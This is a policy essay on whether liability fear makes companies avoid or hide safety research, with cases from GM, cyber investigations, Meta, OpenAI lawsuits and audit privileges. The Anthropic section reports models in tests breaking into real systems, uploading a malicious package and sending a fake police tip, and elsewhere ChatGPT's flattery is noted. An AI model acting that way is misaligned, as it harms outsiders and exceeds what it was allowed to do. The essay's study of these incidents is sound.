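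The training told employees to keep to engineering results, facts and judgments, and listed words to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Corvair-like" (after an earlier GM car with a bad reputation) and "you're toast". Others were words an engineer could hardly do without, including "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety". The training suggested "does not perform to design" in place of "defect". Another memo asked employees who drove company cars to avoid comments like "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen".

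A company can reasonably ask engineers not to exaggerate, but the wording of a report also affects who reads it and how urgently they act. GM's staff had classified the switch as a matter of customer convenience, and the company took years to recall the cars. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. He could not trace this belief to an instruction. Employees may therefore limit their records more than lawyers have asked them to.

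Viscusi thinks GM gave up formal risk analysis because juries had punished it for earlier analyses. He found no mention of any such analysis in Valukas's 315-page report. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but no estimate of the deaths it would prevent has come to light. Using the 13 deaths that GM later acknowledged and the government's value of $9.1 million per life, Viscusi put the benefit at $118 million, so the recall was worth making even on this low count of deaths. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

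This is the best evidence from the car industry that lawsuits stopped a kind of study, but it is weak. Viscusi calls the link between fear of litigation and GM's safety culture a reasonable hypothesis and acknowledges that it is "not known". GM's engineers did investigate the switch. The failure was largely in how they described it and in what the company did next.

### Investigations of cyberattacks

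After a cyberattack, a company has to find out how the intruders got in whether or not it expects a lawsuit, which makes it easier to see how lawyers change the investigation. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on over sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. According to Baker (2022), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, they also interviewed insurance brokers and companies' own security teams.

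The company usually needs a specialist firm to investigate, and often has an outside lawyer hire that firm. US law protects communications with a consultant who is helping a lawyer give legal advice, and documents that a party prepares because it expects to be sued. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, according to figures that Schwarcz and colleagues cite. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

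The protection fails if a court decides that the investigation was really for business purposes. Judges consider who hired and supervised the investigators, what they did, who paid them and who saw the results. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach. The investigators were already under contract to the bank, which had given the report to about fifty employees, its regulators and its accountants. In January 2021 another court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to give a former client an analysis of a cyberattack that had exposed his information. The analysis contained advice on improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff.

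Lawyers have adapted to these tests. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, since such advice looks like an ordinary business service. They insist on firms that know little about the client's network, because a long relationship suggests routine work. They restrict direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff, and limit which employees can learn the conclusions. They commonly refuse to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police, because sharing a document can end its protection. Increasingly, they tell the investigators not to write a final report.

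In these cases the company still studies the attack, but it may learn little. The people who repair the network may never hear the investigators' advice, and without a report, their successors can't check whether anyone followed it. One investigator recalled dealing with a corporate lawyer who specialized in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* argued after the Clark Hill ruling that trying to fit investigations to privilege rules discourages companies from creating useful material and limits its value when they do.

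Lawyers apparently influence research before an attack as well. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a summary of the interview study, describes lawyers shaping companies' regular cyber risk assessments so that plaintiffs will find no paper trail. This is closer to the position of an AI developer testing a model before release. The lawyers influenced the content of these assessments, though, rather than cancelling them.

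The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but they can't show how many companies follow them or how many later attacks the practices made possible. Fear of lawsuits is only one explanation for the practices. Secrecy also protects a company's reputation, since the laws on notifying victims require it to disclose very little. Schwarcz and colleagues mention a more cynical possibility, that emphasizing confidentiality helps lawyers stay in charge of the work.

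The outlook is much less encouraging than in *Catastrophic Liability*, which considered the reporting of software flaws. After an attack, some people already have a reason to sue.

### Insurance and AI risk records

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect something similar to happen with AI. If developers become liable for more harm, they will buy more insurance, and insurers will influence what precautions developers take. In principle, an insurer could reward careful testing with lower premiums, but cyber insurers mostly failed to do this. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details and set premiums largely by a company's revenue and industry.

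The insurers also didn't know which precautions worked, partly because the lawyers they provided to customers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place during an attack. This helped customers avoid liability, but it left the insurers without evidence they needed to price their policies.

Schwarcz and Wolff therefore think that greater liability could lead AI insurers to supply lawyers and symbolic safeguards without making models much safer. In the chatbot example, an outside lawyer might commission the study of long conversations, hear the results by phone, and tell the engineers what to change without telling them how often the model had encouraged self-harm. The company would have done the research, but its engineers could not compare the next model with this one, and the research would not appear in the system card.

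Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies from the insurance side. He works at a start-up that insures AI risks, but did the research before joining it. He concedes that for liability insurers, "sometimes lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety". But he points out that cyber insurers have improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic protections to require. He expects AI risks to be easier to measure in one respect, because testers can attack a live model quite cheaply.

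An insurer that ran or required such tests would give developers a reason to keep records, since a developer with none might pay more for coverage or go without it. This incentive would be weaker if insurers could not enforce such demands. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers kept their assessments undemanding for fear of losing customers to competitors. Plaintiffs could also try to obtain what the insurer learned.

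Trout thinks only changes in the law can solve the problem with lawyers. He wants transparency rules, and he credits data breach notification laws with making it harder for companies to hide incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also favor mandatory reporting and praise California's SB 53 for requiring it, so they and Trout disagree mainly about insurers.

Trout's other proposal, strict liability (liability without fault) for AI catastrophes, is less certain to help. He points to the workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which made US employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was to blame. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But those laws also generally prevented workers from suing their employers for anything more, including punitive damages, and it was usually obvious that an injury had happened at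 work, so employers had little to fear from their own safety records. An AI developer would have more to fear from its records under strict liability, for the reasons Ramakrishnan gives.

### Meta's research on young users

The most direct claims that a company cut back its research concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of Instagram's effects on teenagers. Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had since suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality, and that its lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked studies. Documents that whistleblowers gave to Congress included advice to do sensitive research under attorney-client privilege and to avoid words such as "illegal" when describing the results. Meta denied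 the claims and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. That figure shows that research continued, but not whether researchers could study the questions most likely to produce findings that would harm the company. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The jury did not have to decide whether Meta had curtailed research, but her lawyers had relied heavily on Meta's internal documents, so other companies' lawyers may see the verdict as a reason to want fewer such documents.

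## What AI developers have studied and published under threat of suit

In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, over her son's suicide. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. Since then OpenAI has continued to study how ChatGPT responds to users in distress and has published some unflattering results. Plaintiffs' lawyers have quoted several of OpenAI's publications in their complaints. But outsiders can't see which studies a developer decided against, so the public record is better evidence of how companies use their findings than of whether they avoid looking for risks.

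### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide at sixteen in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed on behalf of his parents, accuses OpenAI both of failing to look for the danger and of knowing about it.

The accusation about testing concerns GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The Raines allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved its launch to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They say this cut months of planned evaluation to a week. The family of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025, make the same allegation in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Their lawyers add that OpenAI spent over six months evaluating the earlier GPT-4, and that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months.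 That gives a jury some idea of what a longer test might find, which plaintiffs usually struggle to prove, but the capabilities found in GPT-4 may have had nothing to do with suicide.

The Raines' claim about what OpenAI knew rests partly on OpenAI's monitoring. They say its software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and never ended a conversation. Their lawyers argue that OpenAI "knew or should have known" of the danger to vulnerable minors, and elsewhere that it actually knew. The Raines want punitive damages, alleging that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety. They found the conversations on Adam's devices after he died, so they did not need any research by OpenAI to sue.

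In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI relied on thorough testing before release and on a scorecard it had published. It also stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Decoder reported that the company also argued he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family disputes this account.

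Both sides can use OpenAI's test results. On 7 August 2025, nineteen days before the Raines sued, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 that also included results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o handled 100% of cases correctly when testers asked a single harmful question about self-harm instructions, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. OpenAI can cite these results as evidence that it tested for self-harm and improved its methods. The Raines' lawyers argue that the perfect score was an illusion, because OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but judged it almost entirely on isolated questions. The two tests may have differed in difficulty, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have run the test with longer conversations in early 2024.

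Publishing the comparison hurt OpenAI by giving the Raines' lawyers the 73.5% figure, which they would otherwise have needed an expert or discovery to get. Wagner described this kind of penalty for knowledge, but here it was probably small, because the Raines already had the conversations and press reports about the rushed launch.

The Raines later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed ChatGPT's restrictions on discussing suicide. Their side promises to prove that the company did so with "full knowledge" that people would die (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*). Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, makes a similar argument about missing tests, attributing his injuries to an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" (Tech Justice Law, *Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint*, 2025). If juries accept this argument,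 developers that choose not to test could also face punitive damages, which would make strategic ignorance much less attractive.

The Raine case has not yet settled that question. OpenAI gave the court the full chat transcripts under seal, and OpenAI (2025) reported in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined several similar cases into one coordinated proceeding, according to Tech Justice Law. By mid-October 2026, neither Raine nor the coordinated cases appeared to have reached a verdict.

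### How plaintiffs use what OpenAI publishes

Lawyers have found OpenAI's explanations of its mistakes more useful than its statistics.

| What OpenAI published | What it disclosed | How plaintiffs have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Post on GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | The model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | Lawyers quote it in the Raine, Carrier and Lines complaints |
| GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | GPT-4o did worse on self-harm in longer conversations | The Raines argue that earlier tests were inadequate |
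| Post on users in crisis, August 2025 | OpenAI can review conversations and pass some to trained staff | Carrier's family argue that it could have intervened |
| Estimates of users in distress, October 2025 | Over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent | Little apparent use so far |
| Statements about an incident involving Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's agents had misbehaved | Eight states cite them in suits over "rogue" agents |

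Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who survived a suicide attempt. His lawyers and others quote an OpenAI post published four months before the Raines sued the company. OpenAI published a later post, on users in crisis, on the day the Raines sued, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported. In that post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, which is close to what the Raines needed to prove. The later post should have been more guarded if fear of lawsuits were enough to silence OpenAI.

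Two months later, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Newser's *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025). Another 0.07%, about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as the Australian Psychological Society noted.

OpenAI released these estimates alongside news of a fix. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Platformer reported that clinicians had reviewed over 1,800 responses, and that the new model gave 39–52% fewer bad ones than GPT-4o. So while the Raine suit was pending, OpenAI paid for a study of the same danger and published evidence that the model in the suit had performed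 worse than its successor. This is good evidence that a lawsuit need not stop research, though it is weaker evidence about research that finds a problem the company can't fix.

Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November, ten days after the estimates appeared, according to Tech Justice Law. The estimates probably didn't prompt the suits, since such complaints take time to prepare. Carrier's lawyers did not use the estimates to set out what OpenAI knew and did. Florida's attorney general, who sued in June 2026, relied mostly on outside studies, news reports and individual cases to argue that ChatGPT endangers the public.

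OpenAI's estimates of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT do little to prove that ChatGPT caused harm, because they count people who were already in distress as well as any whose distress ChatGPT worsened. They also came after many of the injuries. They could still help future plaintiffs, because OpenAI can no longer claim that it didn't know the numbers.

A company can also give plaintiffs a number without doing any research. After the Raines sued, Altman estimated in an interview that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. He based this on the number of suicides worldwide and the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT. The Raines' lawyers have used that estimate too.

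Withholding information is also risky. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed by Edelson PC, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her and to help him stalk her. In August 2025, OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company closed his account but reopened it the next day. When she complained that November, OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says it took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026.

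Her lawyers use the flag to show that OpenAI knew he was dangerous. They also point out that OpenAI had never disclosed this category in its system cards or other safety documents, and infer that such content is widespread on ChatGPT. That inference is weak, since a developer might well monitor for a danger because it is severe, even if it is rare. If OpenAI had not monitored, her lawyers would have had no flag to cite. But the strongest part of her claim is that OpenAI reopened the account and ignored her warning, and a developer could avoid that mistake without monitoring less.

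### Suits over public statements

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that the company released one model after another without enough testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers.

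Deception claims penalize a company for the gap between what it knows and what it tells the public. A developer can close that gap by publishing bad results or by making fewer claims about safety. Its position is worst if it finds a danger, keeps quiet and continues to advertise the product as safe, as GSK learned with Avandia. These suits should therefore encourage developers to publish research they have already done, but they might also make developers more hesitant to start such research.

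Iowa has added a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The claim gives developers another reason to worry about research, because an experiment on an agent with internet access can itself hurt outsiders. The sensible response would be to contain experiments better, but a nervous company might also run fewer of them.

In November 2026, about a month after the states sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

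An executive can give such a warning without commissioning a study, so companies could respond by telling their leaders to be less candid in public while leaving their research unchanged. The suit can't explain anything developers did earlier in the year, before it was filed.

### What developers publish

Some of the best-known gaps in AI developers' safety reporting came before August 2025, after which system cards might have become rarer or thinner if lawsuits made developers more secretive. That spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

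OpenAI has published more on the subject of the lawsuits since the Raines sued. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company said it had still been working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when GPT-5 launched, and it reported on the update that followed. No US statute on frontier AI required this. California's SB 53 has required some disclosures since January 2026, so more recent system cards are weaker evidence of what companies would choose to disclose.

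Independent scores point the other way. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, gives developers a point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. The indicators cover what developers disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

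The drop happened partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. Lawsuits may well explain some of the silence about training data, but those are mostly copyright suits, because authors and publishers can learn from a list of training data whose work a company used. Of the three areas, only effects after release bear directly on injuries like Adam Raine's. The index is therefore weak evidence that fear of injury suits has made developers hide risk research.

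### Publication limits and departures

Journalists and former employees have described limits on what researchers may publish, but they mostly give reasons other than liability. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish papers, mainly to keep ideas from competitors. The restrictions included a six-month embargo on some "strategic" generative AI work. That December, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on how AI could harm the economy. OpenAI was apparently concerned about public opinion, since it would be hard to sue the company over a rise in unemployment. OpenAI responded that it had expanded its economic research.

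Former OpenAI staff have also complained that the company did too little testing. The Raines' lawyers quote William Saunders, a former research engineer, who described safety work as "rushed and not very solid" because of shipping dates. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI, said when he resigned in 2024 that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Both men blamed the pressure to release products.

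In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to US financial regulators that OpenAI illegally barred staff from disclosing safety risks. Their complaint is more direct evidence of suppression, though it concerns what employees could tell outsiders rather than what they could study. More recently, according to Carrier's lawyers, OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. The lawsuit made this allegation public, which supports Jacob and Shapira's view that litigation can expose how a company works.

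By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Digital Market Reports wrote that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to know whether lawyers had removed findings from system cards. But his general criticism of the culture doesn't show whether they did, and he may be unable to discuss legal advice.

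### Damaging findings that Anthropic published

Anthropic has disclosed incidents that a cautious lawyer might have advised it not to disclose. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

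Anthropic then published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It judged the models' behavior to be misaligned, rather than blaming the configuration mistake alone, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. An engineer following General Motors' training on words to avoid could hardly have written such an assessment. An affected company could use it to argue that Anthropic now knows how its models can behave, which would make a similar incident in the future harder to defend.

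In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, as Stanciuc reports. The White House task force then warned developers, according to Eastland.

These disclosures show that the prospect of liability doesn't always outweigh a company's reasons to publish. But Anthropic may have had little choice about revealing some of the facts. The owners of the affected systems could have discovered the break-ins themselves, and Anthropic would then have looked much worse for keeping quiet. Anthropic had more choice about publishing an analysis of why the models behaved as they did, so the analysis is better evidence of candor than the announcement of the incidents.

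### Reasons other than liability

Liability can affect whether developers run a test and whether they publish the result, but so can several other pressures. If the Raines are right about the launch date, competition best explains why OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a short time. Competition also discourages developers from publishing research that would help a rival build a better model. A rival gains much less from learning that ChatGPT sometimes mishandles a suicidal user, so competition is a weaker explanation for not publishing that kind of result.

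Such a result mainly threatens the company's reputation. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement is consistent with protecting its reputation, because it disclosed the danger and the improvement together. A company worried about lawsuits might do the same, since it looks more careful if it has already acted. US courts also generally exclude later safety improvements as proof of negligence, although this rule may not exclude a report on what went wrong before them. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know whether OpenAI has unpublished results on problems it has not fixed.

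Security can justify withholding details even if nobody could sue. A full account of how a model broke into a company's network might help a criminal do the same. But security is a poor reason to withhold the fact that an incident occurred or to avoid studying it, so a developer that does either probably has another motive.

Reporting laws and recruitment give AI developers reasons to be candid about risks, but SB 53 requires only a report to the state, not a public analysis like Anthropic's. Many researchers want to publish and may leave a company that stops them. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. Anthropic presents itself to customers and recruits as unusually concerned with safety, so it may gain more from candor than a company without that reputation.

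### How to isolate the effect of liability

No published study has isolated the effect of liability on what AI developers study or disclose. Comparing OpenAI's publications before and after August 2025 wouldn't isolate that effect, because the Raine suit increased the company's legal risk but also brought bad publicity, attention from politicians and new information about how ChatGPT could fail. By then, developers had also had ten months to follow the Character.AI case. Comparing states would be no more useful than it is for drug companies.

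A better study would compare research on different risks within the same companies. Liability should matter more for research on traceable harms, such as a suicide after saved conversations with a chatbot, than for research on untraceable cyberattacks. Researchers could track both kinds of research before and after a court ruling that made it easier for plaintiffs to obtain internal test records. Such a ruling would change the legal risk without revealing anything new about the models.

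Suppose that before the ruling, developers approved 80% of the studies their staff proposed on each kind of harm. Afterwards, the approval rate fell by 20 percentage points, to 60%, for studies on self-harm and by 5 points, to 75%, for studies on untraceable cyberattacks. If the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the ruling reduced the approval rate for self-harm studies by 15 points more than the rate for cyberattack studies.

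To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know which studies staff proposed, which ones managers rejected, and which were finished but not published. They would also need to count proposals, because staff who expect a refusal may stop asking. Companies are unlikely to volunteer these records, since a list of rejected safety studies would be very useful to a plaintiff. A confidential register that developers had to update whenever they began or cancelled a study would provide some of the data, much as trial registration does for drugs, but it would miss studies that staff were afraid to propose.

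## Protection for self-testing in aviation, lending and environmental law

If fear of penalties and lawsuits stops people from looking for problems, protecting those who look should encourage more people to do so. US regulators have tried this with pilots, lenders and polluting factories. Some schemes are safe harbours, which reduce penalties for those who meet certain conditions. Others are evidentiary privileges, which stop opponents from using a company's test results against it.

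### Pilots and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run such a system because NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

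Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA reports of hazards and mistakes, and NASA analysts remove anything that could identify the people involved. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA who sent a report and may not use reports to punish anyone. These protections don't cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

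The FAA may still learn of a violation some other way and find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The ten days start when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation, so carelessly failing to notice it doesn't extend the deadline.

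The system was receiving over 60,000 reports a year in 2012, according to the business aviation group NBAA (2012), and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Airline and air taxi pilots sent over half of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026. Pilots often file a report to qualify for the protection from penalties, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The growth may also have other causes, such as electronic filing and airlines that forward copies from their own reporting systems.

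NASA credits the reports with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions at critical points in a flight. It has also sent over 8,150 safety alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents this prevented. In 2004, Congress's auditing office found that the FAA and NASA had no formal program for measuring the system's effectiveness (Toffel and Short, 2007, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*). So people report a great deal when they have protection, but the numbers don't show how much they would report without it.

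The system mostly protects individuals from a regulator. It gives airlines no immunity from passengers' lawsuits, and it excludes accidents, the usual reason passengers sue. It also collects reports of problems that people happen to notice at work, so it offers little evidence of whether a company would pay for a study that might reveal new ones.

### Lenders that test themselves for discrimination

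The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. In 1996 Congress gave lenders a privilege for tests of their own compliance, and created a matching one under the Fair Housing Act (Federal Reserve Board 1997). The privilege keeps test results from private plaintiffs as well as from the government, so it is closer to what a company worried about lawsuits would want.

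Suppose a bank sends pairs of fictitious borrowers to one of its branches, with similar finances but of different races, and compares how the staff treat them. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the privilege covers the results, data, drafts and any analysis of them. It doesn't cover the bank's real loan files, or a statistical study of those files, because a protected test must create information that existing records could not provide. BankersOnline, a trade publication, points out that this requirement excludes the traditional ways of checking compliance, such as audits of loan files. The privilege also doesn't stop opponents from finding out whether the bank ran a test, when, and by what method.

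The privilege comes with a duty to identify the cause of any discrimination that the test shows more likely than not occurred, assess how far the problem extends and act to remedy it. If the test identifies a real applicant whom the bank treated unlawfully, the bank must offer that person a remedy, but it need not search its old files for others. A judge who doubts that the bank has done enough can inspect the privileged documents in private.

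The bank loses the privilege if it voluntarily reveals any of the results to the public, an applicant or an agency, or uses them to defend itself. This stops it from publicizing good results while hiding bad ones, but it also penalizes a bank that publishes a bad result so other lenders can learn from it. An AI developer with the same kind of privilege would have to give it up to put its findings in a system card, so the rule could encourage research but discourage publication.

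Outsiders can't easily tell how much lenders use the privilege, because lenders have little reason to announce their tests. But there are reasons to expect that they use it little. Studying its loan files costs a bank less than hiring people to pose as borrowers, and the privilege doesn't apply in lawsuits brought only under state law. Even in a federal case, once a court has found a violation or the bank has admitted one, applicants and agencies can obtain the results for use in determining the penalty or remedy.

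### Environmental audits

In the early 1990s, the brewer Coors and some other companies discovered that practices they had thought harmless were releasing illegal emissions. They told regulators, who might never have found out, and received large fines. Several states reacted by protecting companies that audit themselves. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) lists 25 states that had a privilege for environmental audits by August 2001 and 21 that offered some immunity from penalties; 20 did both.

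EPA objected to the broader laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to withdraw enforcement powers from states that adopted them. In 1995 it introduced an Audit Policy, which reduces fines but creates no privilege. EPA divides a fine into a part that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules and a punitive part based on how serious the violation was. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid the whole punitive part. If it found the violation some other way, it can avoid 75% of that part. EPA also says it will not routinely ask for companies' audit reports.

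Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under EPA's Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. Most of the violations they disclosed were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico studied 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, and compared them with violations EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of the others. The average fine, before any reduction for disclosure, was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in cases that went to court.

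In one large case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. For 511 of the violations, it had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the way EPA reduces fines may explain the pattern. EPA waives the punitive part of the fine for a company that reports a violation, so the company pays only the rest, which equals the money it saved through the violation. A company that keeps quiet risks the full fine. Reporting therefore lowers its expected fine only if the chance that EPA would discover the violation anyway is greater than the non-punitive share of the fine. GTE had saved $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. It gained by reporting if it thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. If a company had saved a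 lot of money by not installing pollution controls, the punitive part might be only half of its fine, and it would gain by reporting only if the chance of discovery was above 50%.

Private lawsuits may have had a similar effect. EPA can reduce its own fines but can't stop other people from suing. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that private parties generally can't sue over a reporting failure that the company has disclosed and corrected, but are more likely to be able to sue over harm from illegal emissions. Companies may therefore have confessed mainly to violations that nobody else could sue them for. This is the environmental evidence most relevant to whether liability deters disclosure, but the data could not separate this explanation from the others. Paperwork violations may be easier to find, and some companies may have confessed to small violations to distract EPA from large ones.

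The counts also don't measure how much auditing companies did. A company that finds a leak, repairs it and tells nobody has done much of what EPA wants but doesn't appear in the data.

### The threat of inspection

A company has little reason to disclose a violation if it doesn't expect regulators to find it. Jodi Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or singled them out for special attention while inviting them to come forward.

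Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, reached a similar conclusion from records of about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations. But only 325 of the facilities disclosed any environmental violation in 2001. That year inspectors visited about 3% of the facilities and found violations at roughly a third of those, or about 6,000. Inspectors tend to choose facilities they suspect, so the uninspected ones probably had a better record, but many violations must have gone undisclosed.

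*Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy. But it compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that regulators had caught, and companies that get caught have usually attracted regulators' attention already. The study could easily have missed an effect that a comparison with companies in general would show. The evidence that the threat of inspection encourages disclosure is still fairly good, though it concerns regulators rather than plaintiffs.

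Companies that disclosed violations also faced fewer inspections. Stafford found that facilities that disclosed in 2001 were less likely to be inspected the next year, and that those with poor records benefited most. Toffel and Short, who studied air pollution, found that those with clean records benefited most. Stafford's result is more worrying, because it suggests that a bad company could keep inspectors away by disclosing a few small violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Regulators may have been right to trust them, although companies already planning to improve may also have been the most willing to disclose.

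EPA has recently put more emphasis on voluntary disclosure. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes a shift towards cooperation and away from adversarial enforcement. If companies disclose mainly because they fear inspections, fewer inspections could lead to fewer disclosures, even if EPA offers generous terms.

### State audit laws and pollution

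The best test of protection is whether it reduces harm. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic emissions from the same industries in different states between 1989 and 2003, as states adopted different audit laws. The study controlled for lasting differences between the industries in each state and for nationwide changes over time.

They found that privilege and limited immunity reduced both pollution and the number of government inspections, while sweeping immunity increased both. Their explanation is that modest protection leads companies to audit themselves and so to find and fix problems sooner. Complete immunity also gives companies a reason to audit, but it leaves them much less reason to prevent violations, since they can escape the penalty by reporting them.

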